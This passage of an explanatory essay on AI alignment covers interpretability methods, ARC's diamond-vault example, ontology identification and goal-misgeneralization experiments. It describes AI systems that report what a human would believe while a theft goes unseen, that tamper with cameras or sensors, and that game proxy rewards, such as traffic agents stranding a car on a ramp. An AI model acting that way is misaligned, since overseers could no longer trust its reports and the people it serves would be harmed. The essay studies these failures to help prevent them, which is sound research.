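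Two further checks indicated that the match for the carry was false. Removing the two-dimensional part of the state found with the map lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1. The small drop isn't conclusive, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The other check was to move the state to many points in the same two-dimensional subspace and record how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry occupied different places, but both groups lay in the region where answers stay the same. Changing the answer required moving at a right angle to the line that separated the groups. By contrast, for subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects in the region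 that produces plural verbs.

A located variable needs the right causes and the right effects, and the network itself has to connect them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect score, where two models agree exactly under interventions, doesn't determine where the lower-level model represents each concept. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the same two models can have more than one alignment map.

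### A reporter that imitates a human judge

If complex maps can find anything, one response is to choose the simplest map that fits the examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, described the danger of doing so in its work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting answers from a system's world model when people can't check them.

In ARC's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. People train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where they know, or think they know, the answer.

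At least two kinds of reporter fit these cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports on them. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera footage and reports that. The two give the same answers until a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor's model may include the theft, but the human simulator still reports that the diamond is there, because a person watching the footage would think so.

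A simplicity penalty can favor the human simulator over the direct translator, which is the one we want. The direct translator can be short if the predictor represents the vault in terms of objects. If the predictor represents the vault in terms of atoms, the translator must specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, a vault and being inside, and it gets longer as the predictor's units become finer. The human simulator also has to extract the footage from the predictor's states, but the predictor produces the footage anyway, and the way a person interprets it doesn't become more complicated with finer units. A predictor that models people well may already contain most of what the simulator needs.

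Suppose the human simulator takes 10,000 fewer bits to write down than the direct translator, and training adds a 17-bit penalty for each wrong answer, about the number of bits needed to pick out one case among 100,000. Training then favors the direct translator only if the training set has at least about 600 cases where the footage would fool people but they found out the truth in some other way. If finer units increase the difference to 100,000 bits, the training set needs about 6,000 such cases. If the labels are only people's conclusions from the footage, the human simulator always matches them, so more data of the same kind will not help.

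A map that is too flexible can appear to find a concept that the system doesn't represent, while one that is too simple can pick out people's beliefs about the concept instead of the concept itself. The length of a faithful translation depends on the system's ontology, which the investigator doesn't know in advance.

People's examples also leave some cases undecided. If a dog were turned into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, it would look healthy and its organs would work, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would be just as good as the original. Both changes are nearly invisible at the level of detail at which most people think about dogs and diamonds, and whether they matter depends on what people want from the dog or the diamond.

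One argument uses such cases to question whether any method could find reliable reporters automatically. Suppose a method always produces a reporter that never wrongly answers "yes" and that correctly answers at least one new case. Adding that case to the training set and repeating the process would eventually extend a few easy examples to correct answers everywhere, even where the answer depends on human values that the examples don't contain. The usual reply is to let the reporter decline to answer unclear cases. A planner could then choose only plans where the answer is clearly "yes", but the reporter would still have to recognize that a mirrored dog is an unclear case and a dog in a different room isn't.

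### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of grain

Probes and interventions start from a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that MacMillan and Ouellette used, instead produces a list of candidate features, called a dictionary, which researchers then try to name. For an internal state x, its encoder gives each feature a strength of zero or more, and its decoder adds up the features in proportion to their strengths to produce an approximation x̂. Training minimizes

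(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (a penalty for active features),

so that only a few features are active for any one input. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate approximation.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, which affects how fine-grained the features are. In one example of what researchers call feature splitting, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

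In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would find the model's true units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). They trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The table shows four of them.

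| Features in the dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error was still falling at the largest size, so these figures don't show a size at which the dictionary is complete. To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on the error. Some features replaced similar ones in the smaller dictionary, while others added new information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary was noticeably worse at reconstructing text containing it.

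Larger dictionaries also combine features, so they aren't simply finer versions of smaller ones. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six features uses two of them to describe a blue square, one for "blue" and one for "square". A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The penalty on active features favors the larger dictionary, although that dictionary adds no information and has no feature for "blue" in general.

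Leask and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they trained another sparse autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary. The second autoencoder broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given a description of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. However, the breakdown explained only about 55 percent of the variation among the features, and the study covered just two fairly small language models. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The size resembles the budget in the information bottleneck, since someone looking for "patient" might find one feature at one size and a dozen at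 another.

A sparsity penalty can also make a coarse feature stay off in some cases it should cover, a problem called absorption. Suppose a hospital system's state contains a pattern u whenever a patient is uncomfortable, and a second pattern v if the cause is nausea. Of 100 records of uncomfortable patients, 20 involve nausea. A dictionary with separate features for u and v has 80 + 2 × 20 = 120 activations across these records. Another dictionary has a "nausea" feature that stands for u and v together, and its "uncomfortable" feature stays off when a patient is nauseous. This second dictionary reconstructs every record equally well with only 100 activations, so the penalty favors it. Anyone who uses its "uncomfortable" feature to find uncomfortable patients will miss every nauseous one. The feature still looks reliable to someone who checks only the records where it is active, since all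 of those patients are uncomfortable.

Nested dictionaries, also known as Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, counter this by training several sizes at once. The first few features must reconstruct the state as well as they can on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them. In the hospital example, suppose that u and v are at right angles and have length 1, and that the smallest group contains only the "uncomfortable" feature. If this feature is active for nauseous patients, the smallest group leaves out only v, and the squared error is 1 per record. If absorption turns the feature off, the group leaves out both patterns, and the error is 2. Over the 20 records, absorption now adds 20 units of error and removes 20 activations, so it raises the training loss if the penalty per activation is less than one unit of error.

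Nesting therefore protects coarse features from finer ones and lets a researcher look for a concept at several levels of detail in one dictionary. It doesn't determine which group matches the level of detail of human concepts. The researcher still chooses the group sizes, and coarse features are those that help reconstruct many states, whether or not people have words for them.

### Content that a model can put into words

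A language model can also answer questions about its own concepts, but its answers may draw on only a small part of its internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary, the study finds the direction in a layer that makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce that word now or later. The part of a state that the model can readily put into words is a combination of a few of these directions.

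For a typical concept, the verbalizable part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of the concept's internal representation, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When researchers swapped in the verbalizable part of another item's representation, that item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping in the remaining part at the same strength had this effect in only 5 percent.

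A model can also use a property without having its name in the verbalizable part of its state. When the next word in a passage had to be an adjective, the model predicted one, but the method didn't find the word "adjective". It did find the word when a question before the same passage asked for the part of speech. A monitor that relies on the verbalizable part could therefore miss a concept guiding the model's behavior. The basic method also has directions only for single vocabulary items, so it can't directly show a unit that people have no word for.

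### Evidence that would justify a claim

Researchers would need several kinds of evidence to claim that they have found the concept "comfortable" in a hospital system at the level of individual patients. Each row of this checklist gives a test and the mistake it guards against.

| Evidence | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| The map works on new kinds of patients, wards and treatments. | It has memorized the training cases. |
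| The same kind of map does much worse on raw inputs, untrained networks and random labels. | The map computes the concept itself. |
| Swapping the variable between new pairs of patients changes the system's decisions as the concept requires. | The system carries the information but doesn't use it. |
| Removing the variable harms decisions about comfort more than removing a random part of the same size. | The map has steered the output through a connection that the system doesn't use. |
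| Without any intervention, comfortable and uncomfortable patients already lie in regions that lead to the appropriate decisions. | The map has joined an unrelated cause and effect. |
| Similar results appear with other training runs and dictionary sizes, and the variable has no gaps where a finer feature takes over. | The unit is a product of the method, or absorption has left holes in it. |
| When nurses are known to be wrong, the map follows the patient's condition. | It imitates a human judge. |
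| The value stays the same when only the patient's facial muscles or the average comfort of the other patients changes. | The variable belongs to a finer or coarser level. |

The last two tests require unusual cases, such as a patient who is in pain but has a relaxed face. On an ordinary ward, a variable for relaxed faces could pass the other six tests, because faces and comfort nearly always change together.

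## How can a goal attach to a neighbouring level of description?

We can't tell from ordinary cases whether a system on a hospital ward has learned to pursue patients' comfort or their relaxed faces. The same ambiguity arises between levels of description. A neighbouring level is one step finer or coarser than the intended level, and its variables change together with the intended ones in familiar situations. For a goal about patients, the finer level might describe cells and hormones, and the coarser level might describe averages over the ward.

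People state a goal, or reward a system for achieving it, in situations where variables at both levels of description rise and fall together. Both variables then rank the familiar outcomes in the same order, so the system may end up pursuing the wrong one without losing any reward. This does no harm while the system is too weak to get far from those outcomes. But a strong system searches for outcomes that score much higher than anything in its training, and in some of those the two variables no longer rise and fall together.

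### Healthy people, healthy cells and average health

Suppose people want a system to keep many people healthy. Each person has a health score from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect health, and S is the sum of the scores. The intended goal is a large S.

*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has about 30 trillion human cells. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that everyone has this many and that the share of a person's cells that are healthy equals their health score. If S is the sum of everyone's health scores and T is the number of healthy human cells grown outside bodies, the world has 30 trillion × S + T healthy human cells. With N people, average health is S/N.

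If the system is trained in a town that always has 100 residents and no cell cultures, the three quantities are S, 30 trillion × S and S/100. Any treatment that raises one of them raises the others, so no number of examples from this town can show which one the system has learned. If the population could change, a single death could distinguish the sum from the average, though not from the cell count. For example, if average health is 0.9 and a resident with a score of 0.5 dies, the sum falls from 90 to 89.5, but the average over the living rises from 0.9 to about 0.904.

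Later the system becomes able to change N and T, and it has three options.

| Option | Sum of health scores | Healthy cells (trillions) | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 people, each with a score of 0.9 | 90 | 2,700 | 0.9 |
| B: no people, but human cells in tanks | 0 | 4,000 | undefined |
| C: 10 people in perfect health | 10 | 300 | 1 |

The intended goal favors A. A system that maximizes the number of healthy cells chooses B, because the tanks hold more cells than 100 bodies do. A system that maximizes average health chooses C. (The average for B is zero divided by zero, so its rank depends on how a programmer handled that case.)

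B also takes few resources. Sender, Fuchs and Milo estimate that about 84 percent of a person's cells are red blood cells, which are tiny. Packed together, 4,000 trillion of them would take up about 360 litres, or roughly two bathtubs. If the system has fixed resources, it can maintain far more cells in tanks than in people, since people also need food, homes and company.

The two errors differ in whether the wrong level keeps enough information to express the intended goal. The complete arrangement of cells determines which people exist and how healthy they are, so someone could in principle state the goal exactly in terms of cells. That statement would have to specify which arrangements make up a living person, whereas a cell count is shorter and agrees with it everywhere in the town. An average discards the number of people, so a system that represented only averages could not represent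 the intended goal.

### Sensor readings and means to an end

A goal can also attach to a sensor reading or a reward signal, as in the example of the thief who puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI alignment website, describes an agent that wants its webcam to show pictures of diamonds. The agent could succeed without making any diamonds by getting something to take over the webcam and feed it such pictures.

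The diamond, the light it reflects, the camera image and the reward form a causal chain, so an intervention on a later link can leave the earlier ones unchanged. A person's cells make her up rather than being a later link in a chain that starts with her, so her bodily health can't change while all her cells and their arrangement stay the same. A perfectly accurate, tamper-proof instrument would therefore solve the webcam problem but not the tank problem, because B would still rank first on an accurate count of healthy cells.

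A different kind of error is to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its final goal but then returns to an ordinary state for a very long time. A small reward for an intermediate step can keep the agent at that step permanently. For example, if the final goal gives a reward of 1,000 but the agent can reach it only once in 100,000 steps, the reward averages 0.01 per step. The agent would collect more by staying at the intermediate step for 0.02 per step. A hospital system would make this mistake if it stocked medicine but never gave it to patients. The error is not one of level, because a stock of medicine is neither a finer nor a coarser description of the patients.

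Real measures often combine several of these errors. A hospital's average score on a patient questionnaire is coarser than a description of each patient, and it is also further along a causal chain, because patients have to fill in the form.

### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

The best-known example of a goal that no longer matches anything in a model once the model becomes finer is making real diamonds. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a program that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond to avoid the complexity of human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of its number of neutrons. The program's score is the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way. Even this definition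 needed a correction, because a version quoted by a reader, Malcolm Ocean, required three bonds instead of four, which describes graphite. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented that he doubted the problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

Arbital describes a case in which programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent that represents every hypothesis about the world as a simulation of indivisible atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is to maximize the number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent also has a fixed rule for converting simulated light at its webcam into the data it expects to receive.

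Then the agent observes experiments in nuclear physics. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do, but nothing connects its efforts to the diamonds the programmers had in mind.

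In effect, the agent values only diamonds made of indivisible carbon. Arbital points out that the agent would behave the same way if it believed the universe was made of quarks but considered everything in that universe equally good.

This agent's goal stays at the level of atoms and no longer refers to anything. A more flexible agent would adopt the new physics and then restate its goal in the new terms, a step that Arbital calls utility rebinding. Arbital reported no known candidate formula for this step, although Peter de Blanc had proposed a mapping between old and new models in 2011. Rebinding can attach a goal to the wrong thing. Before nuclear physics, chemists could identify carbon by its reactions or by its atomic weight of about 12. The new model separates these into having six protons and having twelve protons and neutrons in total. About 99 percent of natural carbon has both properties,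 so ordinary samples hardly distinguish the two definitions. Only the first definition includes carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as other carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition also includes it, but he could write "any number of neutrons" only because he already knew about neutrons.

The choice makes little practical difference in this case, because even a maximizer that accepts carbon-14 would have reason to avoid it. Half of any carbon-14 decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. By then, an atom in a carbon-14 diamond would still count only if it and its four neighbours had all survived, which has a probability of 1/32.

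A goal that attaches to a coarser neighbouring level could do more damage. Suppose the agent learned its goal from a jeweller's stock instead of a written definition, and came to value hard, clear, sparkling stones. Moissanite fits that description well enough to serve as a substitute for diamond. But it is silicon carbide, in which each carbon atom is bonded to four silicon atoms and to no other carbon, so no amount of it would count as diamond by Yudkowsky's definition.

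### Does better physics remove the carbon atom?

Someone who expects natural abstractions can object that "carbon atom" is a stable concept, which nuclear physics explained but did not replace. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts, while knocking a proton out of the most common carbon nucleus takes about 16 million electronvolts. Chemical reactions therefore leave the nucleus intact, and predicting them requires almost no information about its internal structure. Any system with limited computing power would benefit from keeping the concept.

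Arbital accepts part of this. A realistic agent would have a map with several levels, and would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. For such an agent, nuclear physics adds a level beneath atoms without replacing them, so a goal about carbon atoms can stay at the atomic level. The strange behavior in the thought experiment then comes from a design that rules out nuclei in advance, not from their discovery.

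This objection is strong in the case of carbon, and human experience gives it some further support. Most people who learn about atoms go on caring about their families, so a mind can evidently acquire a finer level of description without moving its goals there. Nobody knows how people do this well enough to build it into a machine, however, and Arbital suggests that someone who is distressed to learn that the world is only atoms, and can't see where love or persons fit in, has a version of the agent's problem.

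The objection is weaker for concepts without such a wide gap between them and the level below. Nuclei stay fixed while molecules react, but the parts of a brain change as the person does. Arbital's example is chimpanzees, which have brain regions similar to ours but smaller frontal cortices, and which can plan and perhaps empathize but lack recursive language. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide how much of each is enough, and so whether chimpanzees count. That is a moral question, and the old concept doesn't settle it even if the facts about chimpanzee brains are perfectly clear.

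The problem can also arise without new physics. Arbital expects the most efficient way to represent diamonds to change much earlier, through better computation. So even if a concept survives in a system's world model, the goal may not stay attached to it, because the goal may refer to a representation that the system has replaced with a more efficient one.

### When the human is absent

A goal could instead refer to human approval, which seems to leave the choice of level to people. One argument in the debate over the quantum-field system described earlier is that this may not work. Suppose trainers correct the system whenever its output differs from a philosopher's judgment, hoping it learns to track what the philosopher believes. In the system's terms, the same judgments also correspond to pressure waves in the air of a particular room and to the states of transistors in the computer that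 stores the philosopher's writings, and these all match the philosopher's beliefs during training.

Then the philosopher leaves. The system can still predict the air in the room perfectly, but the air no longer carries any moral philosophy. Nothing physical now corresponds to what the philosopher would approve of, so the system falls back on whatever function of the fields it learned while the philosopher was present, and nobody is there to correct it. According to the argument's proponent, the system can still maximize this function, and the result probably won't resemble anything the philosopher would want.

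An opponent replied that this is an ordinary failure to generalize, which developers routinely catch by testing a system on held-out data and fix by retraining it. If the system relied on details that held only during training, it would perform worse on data produced afterwards, and a company losing money as a result would have a strong incentive to fix it. The opponent also thought that the problem required near-omniscience about the physical surroundings of the training data, which would come very late if ever. On this view, the problem comes from the system's accidental access to those surroundings, so an omniscient system with ordinary human concepts could have it too, while a less knowledgeable system with alien concepts could avoid it.

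The proponent answered that held-out data share the accidental regularities of the training data because they come from the same source. More importantly, the data that would reveal the failure never exist, because no test set can record what a person would have approved of in a situation that no person ever judges.

Developers could get closer to such a test than this answer implies by letting a system act with nobody watching and showing the results to people a month later. But a later judgment is still a physical event that the system could predict, so the test would leave out cases that people never see or can't understand. The opponent's best reply may be to avoid these cases by always keeping someone available, which limits where people can use the system.

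The argument also mixes two kinds of error. One is attaching the goal to something further along the causal chain from the philosopher's beliefs, such as air, transistors or the webcam image. The other depends on the level of description. The goal has one simple thing to attach to in a system with a variable for the philosopher, but in a system with only fields, the philosopher is one of countless patterns that fitted the training data equally well.

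### Experiments on goal misgeneralization

Researchers have produced the general mechanism in small game-playing agents. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls their definition semi-formal. The definition requires that the agent's behavior be better explained by a goal than by having none, and that the agent earn low reward by the intended standard, but it sets no threshold for "low".

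*Institutional AI* (2026) summarizes the main experiments. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In a third game, where agents used keys to open chests, there were twice as many chests as keys during training. When the proportions were reversed, the agents collected every key, although they needed only half of them.

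Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how rare the revealing situations have to be for this to happen. They call a situation distinguishing if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose more than some amount C of the intended reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and training finds a policy within some margin ε of the best one. They prove that if distinguishing situations make up at most a fraction ε of training, training may accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere.

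For example, suppose one training situation in 1,000 is distinguishing and ε is 0.01. A policy with the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 in training, well below ε. If 90 percent of situations after training are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy falls short of the best possible reward by more than 0.45. The result implies that a system may not learn to value the sum rather than the average from a few deaths in the town's records, even though those deaths distinguish the two in principle.

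Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a training method in which a second program looks for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst when the cheese is far from the corner, so the program keeps producing those mazes. Agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on random mazes, though the method didn't always work. The method needs a reliable reward in the unusual cases, and it can only produce cases that the simulator allows, so a simulator of the town that leaves out cell cultures would never produce option B.

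If training leaves several goals open, something else has to determine which one the agent acquires. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested the agents in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Among the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects, a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually mattered more than color, which fits earlier findings about this type of network.

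Goals from the first stage also persisted and affected what the agents learned in the second. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model explains how. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and training raises both equally until the sum reaches 1. After training on red crosses, "red" and "cross" are each worth 1/2. If the agent then trains on black crosses, "cross" already supplies half of the required value. Training splits the missing half equally, so "black" ends up at 1/4 and "cross" at 3/4, while "red" stays at 1/2. An agent that had trained only on black crosses would value "black" at 1/2.

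If levels of description behave like colors and shapes, a system that came to value a cell-level variable early would be less likely to come to value a person-level one later, because the first would already account for most of the reward. This is speculative, since Brown and Young's model assumes that values add up, and they note that this may not hold for goals with a more complex structure.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different strengths on nine deliberately flawed rewards across four simulated tasks, varying the agents' size, among other things. With five of the rewards, stronger agents did worse by the intended standard, and in four of these cases the decline was sudden once agents reached a certain size. But stronger agents that pursue a substitute don't always do worse on the real goal. In an aircraft game, larger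 agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more points.

In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Small agents let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the others a little. Larger agents kept the car stopped on the ramp so that the cars on the highway could go faster. Average speed can rise this way even as the average commute gets longer. If ten cars each travel 10 kilometres at 80 kilometres per hour, the average trip takes 7.5 minutes. If nine of them speed up to 100 and the tenth slows to 2, the average speed rises to 90.2, but the average trip takes 35.4 minutes.

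Pan and colleagues' traffic task resembles option C, because an average improves at the expense of someone whose loss barely changes it. But it isn't a good model of variables that move together, because Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were negatively correlated in this task, unlike in the others they tested.

The table lists how the intended target relates to the substitute in each experiment.

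| Experiment | Intended target | Substitute | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | the coin | the end of the level | an object and its usual place |
| cheese mazes | the cheese | a corner | an object and its usual place |
| keys and chests | opened chests | keys | an end and a means |
| Brown and Young | an object of one color and shape | objects that share one of these | two properties of an object |
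| Pan and colleagues, traffic | short average commute | high average speed | two averages over the same cars |

These experiments show that an agent can acquire the wrong one of two correlated goals, and Pan and colleagues' results show that greater capability can make the consequences worse. But none of the experiments separates levels of description, so it is still an inference that agents can confuse a whole with its parts, or an individual with an average, in the same way.

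An experiment could test whether an agent values creatures or the squares they are made of by having it choose between two enclosures. In training, the enclosures contain only creatures, each a block of nine squares, so the number of squares is always nine times the number of creatures. The agent earns a reward for every creature in the enclosure it picks. In the test, one enclosure has two creatures, or 18 squares, and the other has 25 loose squares. An agent that values creatures should pick the first enclosure, and one that values squares should pick the second. The researchers would have to vary the creatures' color and position during training so that the agent couldn't rely on either. They could also look inside the network for a variable that represents whole creatures, because an agent might have one and still pick the loose squares.

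## What could keep a goal at the intended level?

A test can reveal which level an agent's goal has attached to, but the agent may adopt a finer model of the world after the test. Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve a goal through such a change. None is ready for a large system, and some are closer to principles than to procedures.

### Goals over sensor data

A system's sensors can stay the same while its ontology changes. De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a programmer can therefore avoid the problem by defining the goal over percepts, the data the sensors deliver. New physics changes how an agent explains a camera image, but not the set of possible images. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximize the numbers that arrive on its reward channel.

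De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those changes. Suppose a system's goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees. Warming the air in an ordinary room by one degree takes about 60,000 joules, while warming a gram of glass around the sensor by the same amount takes less than one. A finer model leaves this goal well defined but gives the system more ways to warm only the glass. A goal defined over percepts also can't distinguish between outcomes that look alike. If a sedated patient and a comfortable one produce the same video and heart rate, any goal defined over those data gives the two outcomes equal value.

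One repair is to define the goal in terms of what causes the percepts. People would label pictures of diamonds, and the system would value whatever causes such pictures in its model. Arbital notes that this requires a model in which one can look up causes, such as a network of variables that influence one another over time. An arbitrary program that predicts pixels may have no such structure. Even with a suitable model, the labels may not determine which level of cause the system values. A video of a relaxed patient has many causes, including the muscles in her face, the nerves that control them and her comfort. If these causes always occur together, the labels fit all of them equally well.

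A commenter on Arbital's article defends a less direct use of percepts. If a system learned what a "programmer" is from its perceptions, it can use the same learning mechanism again after it adopts a new physical theory. This would keep the goal from losing its meaning, which is what happened to the goal of the agent that believed only in indivisible atoms. But any ambiguity in the original examples would remain after the system relearned the concept from them.

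### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc's own method keeps the goal in the world and translates it. It applies to finite models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. The agent's actions and possible sensor readings are the same in the old model and the new one. The method has five steps:

1. Write each model as a set of tables. For every action, a table T gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A further table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.
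2. Introduce a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the reverse.
3. Compare two predictions for every new state and action. One comes directly from the new model. For the other, translate the state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. Do the same starting from the old states, and compare the sensor readings too.
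4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total disagreement as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the states, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models, the total disagreement is

Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sum runs over the actions. The total is zero if the two models differ only in the names of their states.

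De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A program improved φ and ψ step by step from random starting values, and de Blanc kept the best of ten runs. In that run, φ matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the second new square with the second old one, and the fourth new square with the third old one. It split the middle square about equally between the two old interior squares. The new right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other square has a value of 0, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

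The translation is still far from exact. If the agent steps right from the middle square, it is certain to reach the fourth square. Going through the old model gives only a 36 percent chance of that and a 50 percent chance of reaching the right end, because the old corridor is one square too short. The goal still carries over because the agent can see the ends of the corridor.

Colthurst (2013) objects that the translated goal may be too coarse. Suppose the agent's old model had positions 0 to 9 on a line, with higher positions better, and its new model has positions 0 to 99. If φ drops the last digit, moving from 41 to 49 gains nothing, but moving from 49 to 50 gains a full point. Colthurst would choose the most plausible new goal whose average over each old position equals the old value. If smooth goals count as more plausible, this could give x/10 − 0.45, which rises steadily. A reply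 to Colthurst notes that φ deals in probabilities and can itself smooth the steps. In de Blanc's corridor, for example, old values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would become roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

More generally, Colthurst argues that the programmer must supply preferences about how to extend preferences. An agent that avoids gambling with one resource has no particular reason to be careful with another it discovers later, unless someone has built in a rule for such cases.

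The method can also attach a goal to the wrong state without any sign of the error. Suppose an old model of a ward has a comfortable state, in which patients are quiet, and an uncomfortable state, in which they call out. The new model adds a sedated state, in which patients are also quiet. If patients always stay in the same state, the best φ maps "sedated" to "comfortable", and sedation gets the same value as comfort. The remaining disagreement is two bits, the same as if the new model had instead split the comfortable patients into those lying on their left side and those lying on their right. The score measures how well the models match, so it can't separate a harmless distinction from one that people care about.

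De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. If the old model has ten yes-or-no variables and the new one has twenty, φ alone has more than a billion entries. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors and time steps of different lengths. He recommends studying how people reinterpret their own values.

### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* starts with someone who values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining moving particles gives her no feeling of warmth, so she might conclude that nothing is really warm. The article recommends that when X turns out to consist of Y, she should by default value Y as she valued X. She can check the result by asking what she would value if she had always known about particles and nobody had suggested that this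 was a reason for despair.

This rule is easy to misapply in a way that moves a goal down a level. A person's bodily health consists in the condition of her cells, but it doesn't follow that each healthy cell has a 30-trillionth of the value of a healthy person. In the article's example, a sock is a set of threads woven into a certain shape, so a heap of the same threads isn't a sock. A healthy person likewise corresponds to a whole arrangement of cells, which the tanks of cultured cells lack.

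The nearest counterpart in the new ontology can also be the wrong choice. People once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed that this fluid made warmth valuable could look for the most similar thing in modern physics, perhaps electricity. The article suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to the motion of particles. When a theory didn't depend on a factual mistake, the article leaves the choice open. A believer in private property who learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air could either adapt her theory to a changing set of atoms or start again from her intuitions about ownership.

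This makes the proposal hard to automate. The system would have to know which of a person's beliefs express what she values and which are mistaken explanations of it. A programmer would also have to build in the rule that the system should carry out the rescue, since the article concedes that an agent could drop warmth from its values and be just as consistent.

Arbital's article on ontology identification sketches a more mechanical version. Programmers would describe the structure of the thing they want, and a program would search each new model for whatever fits. For diamond, the program might look for units made of six each of three kinds of particle, with each unit bound to four similar units in a tetrahedral pattern. The description has to be detailed, because atoms in silicon and germanium crystals also bind to four others of the same kind in that pattern. Nobody knows how to describe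 a comparable structure for comfort.

### Redirecting the system's search

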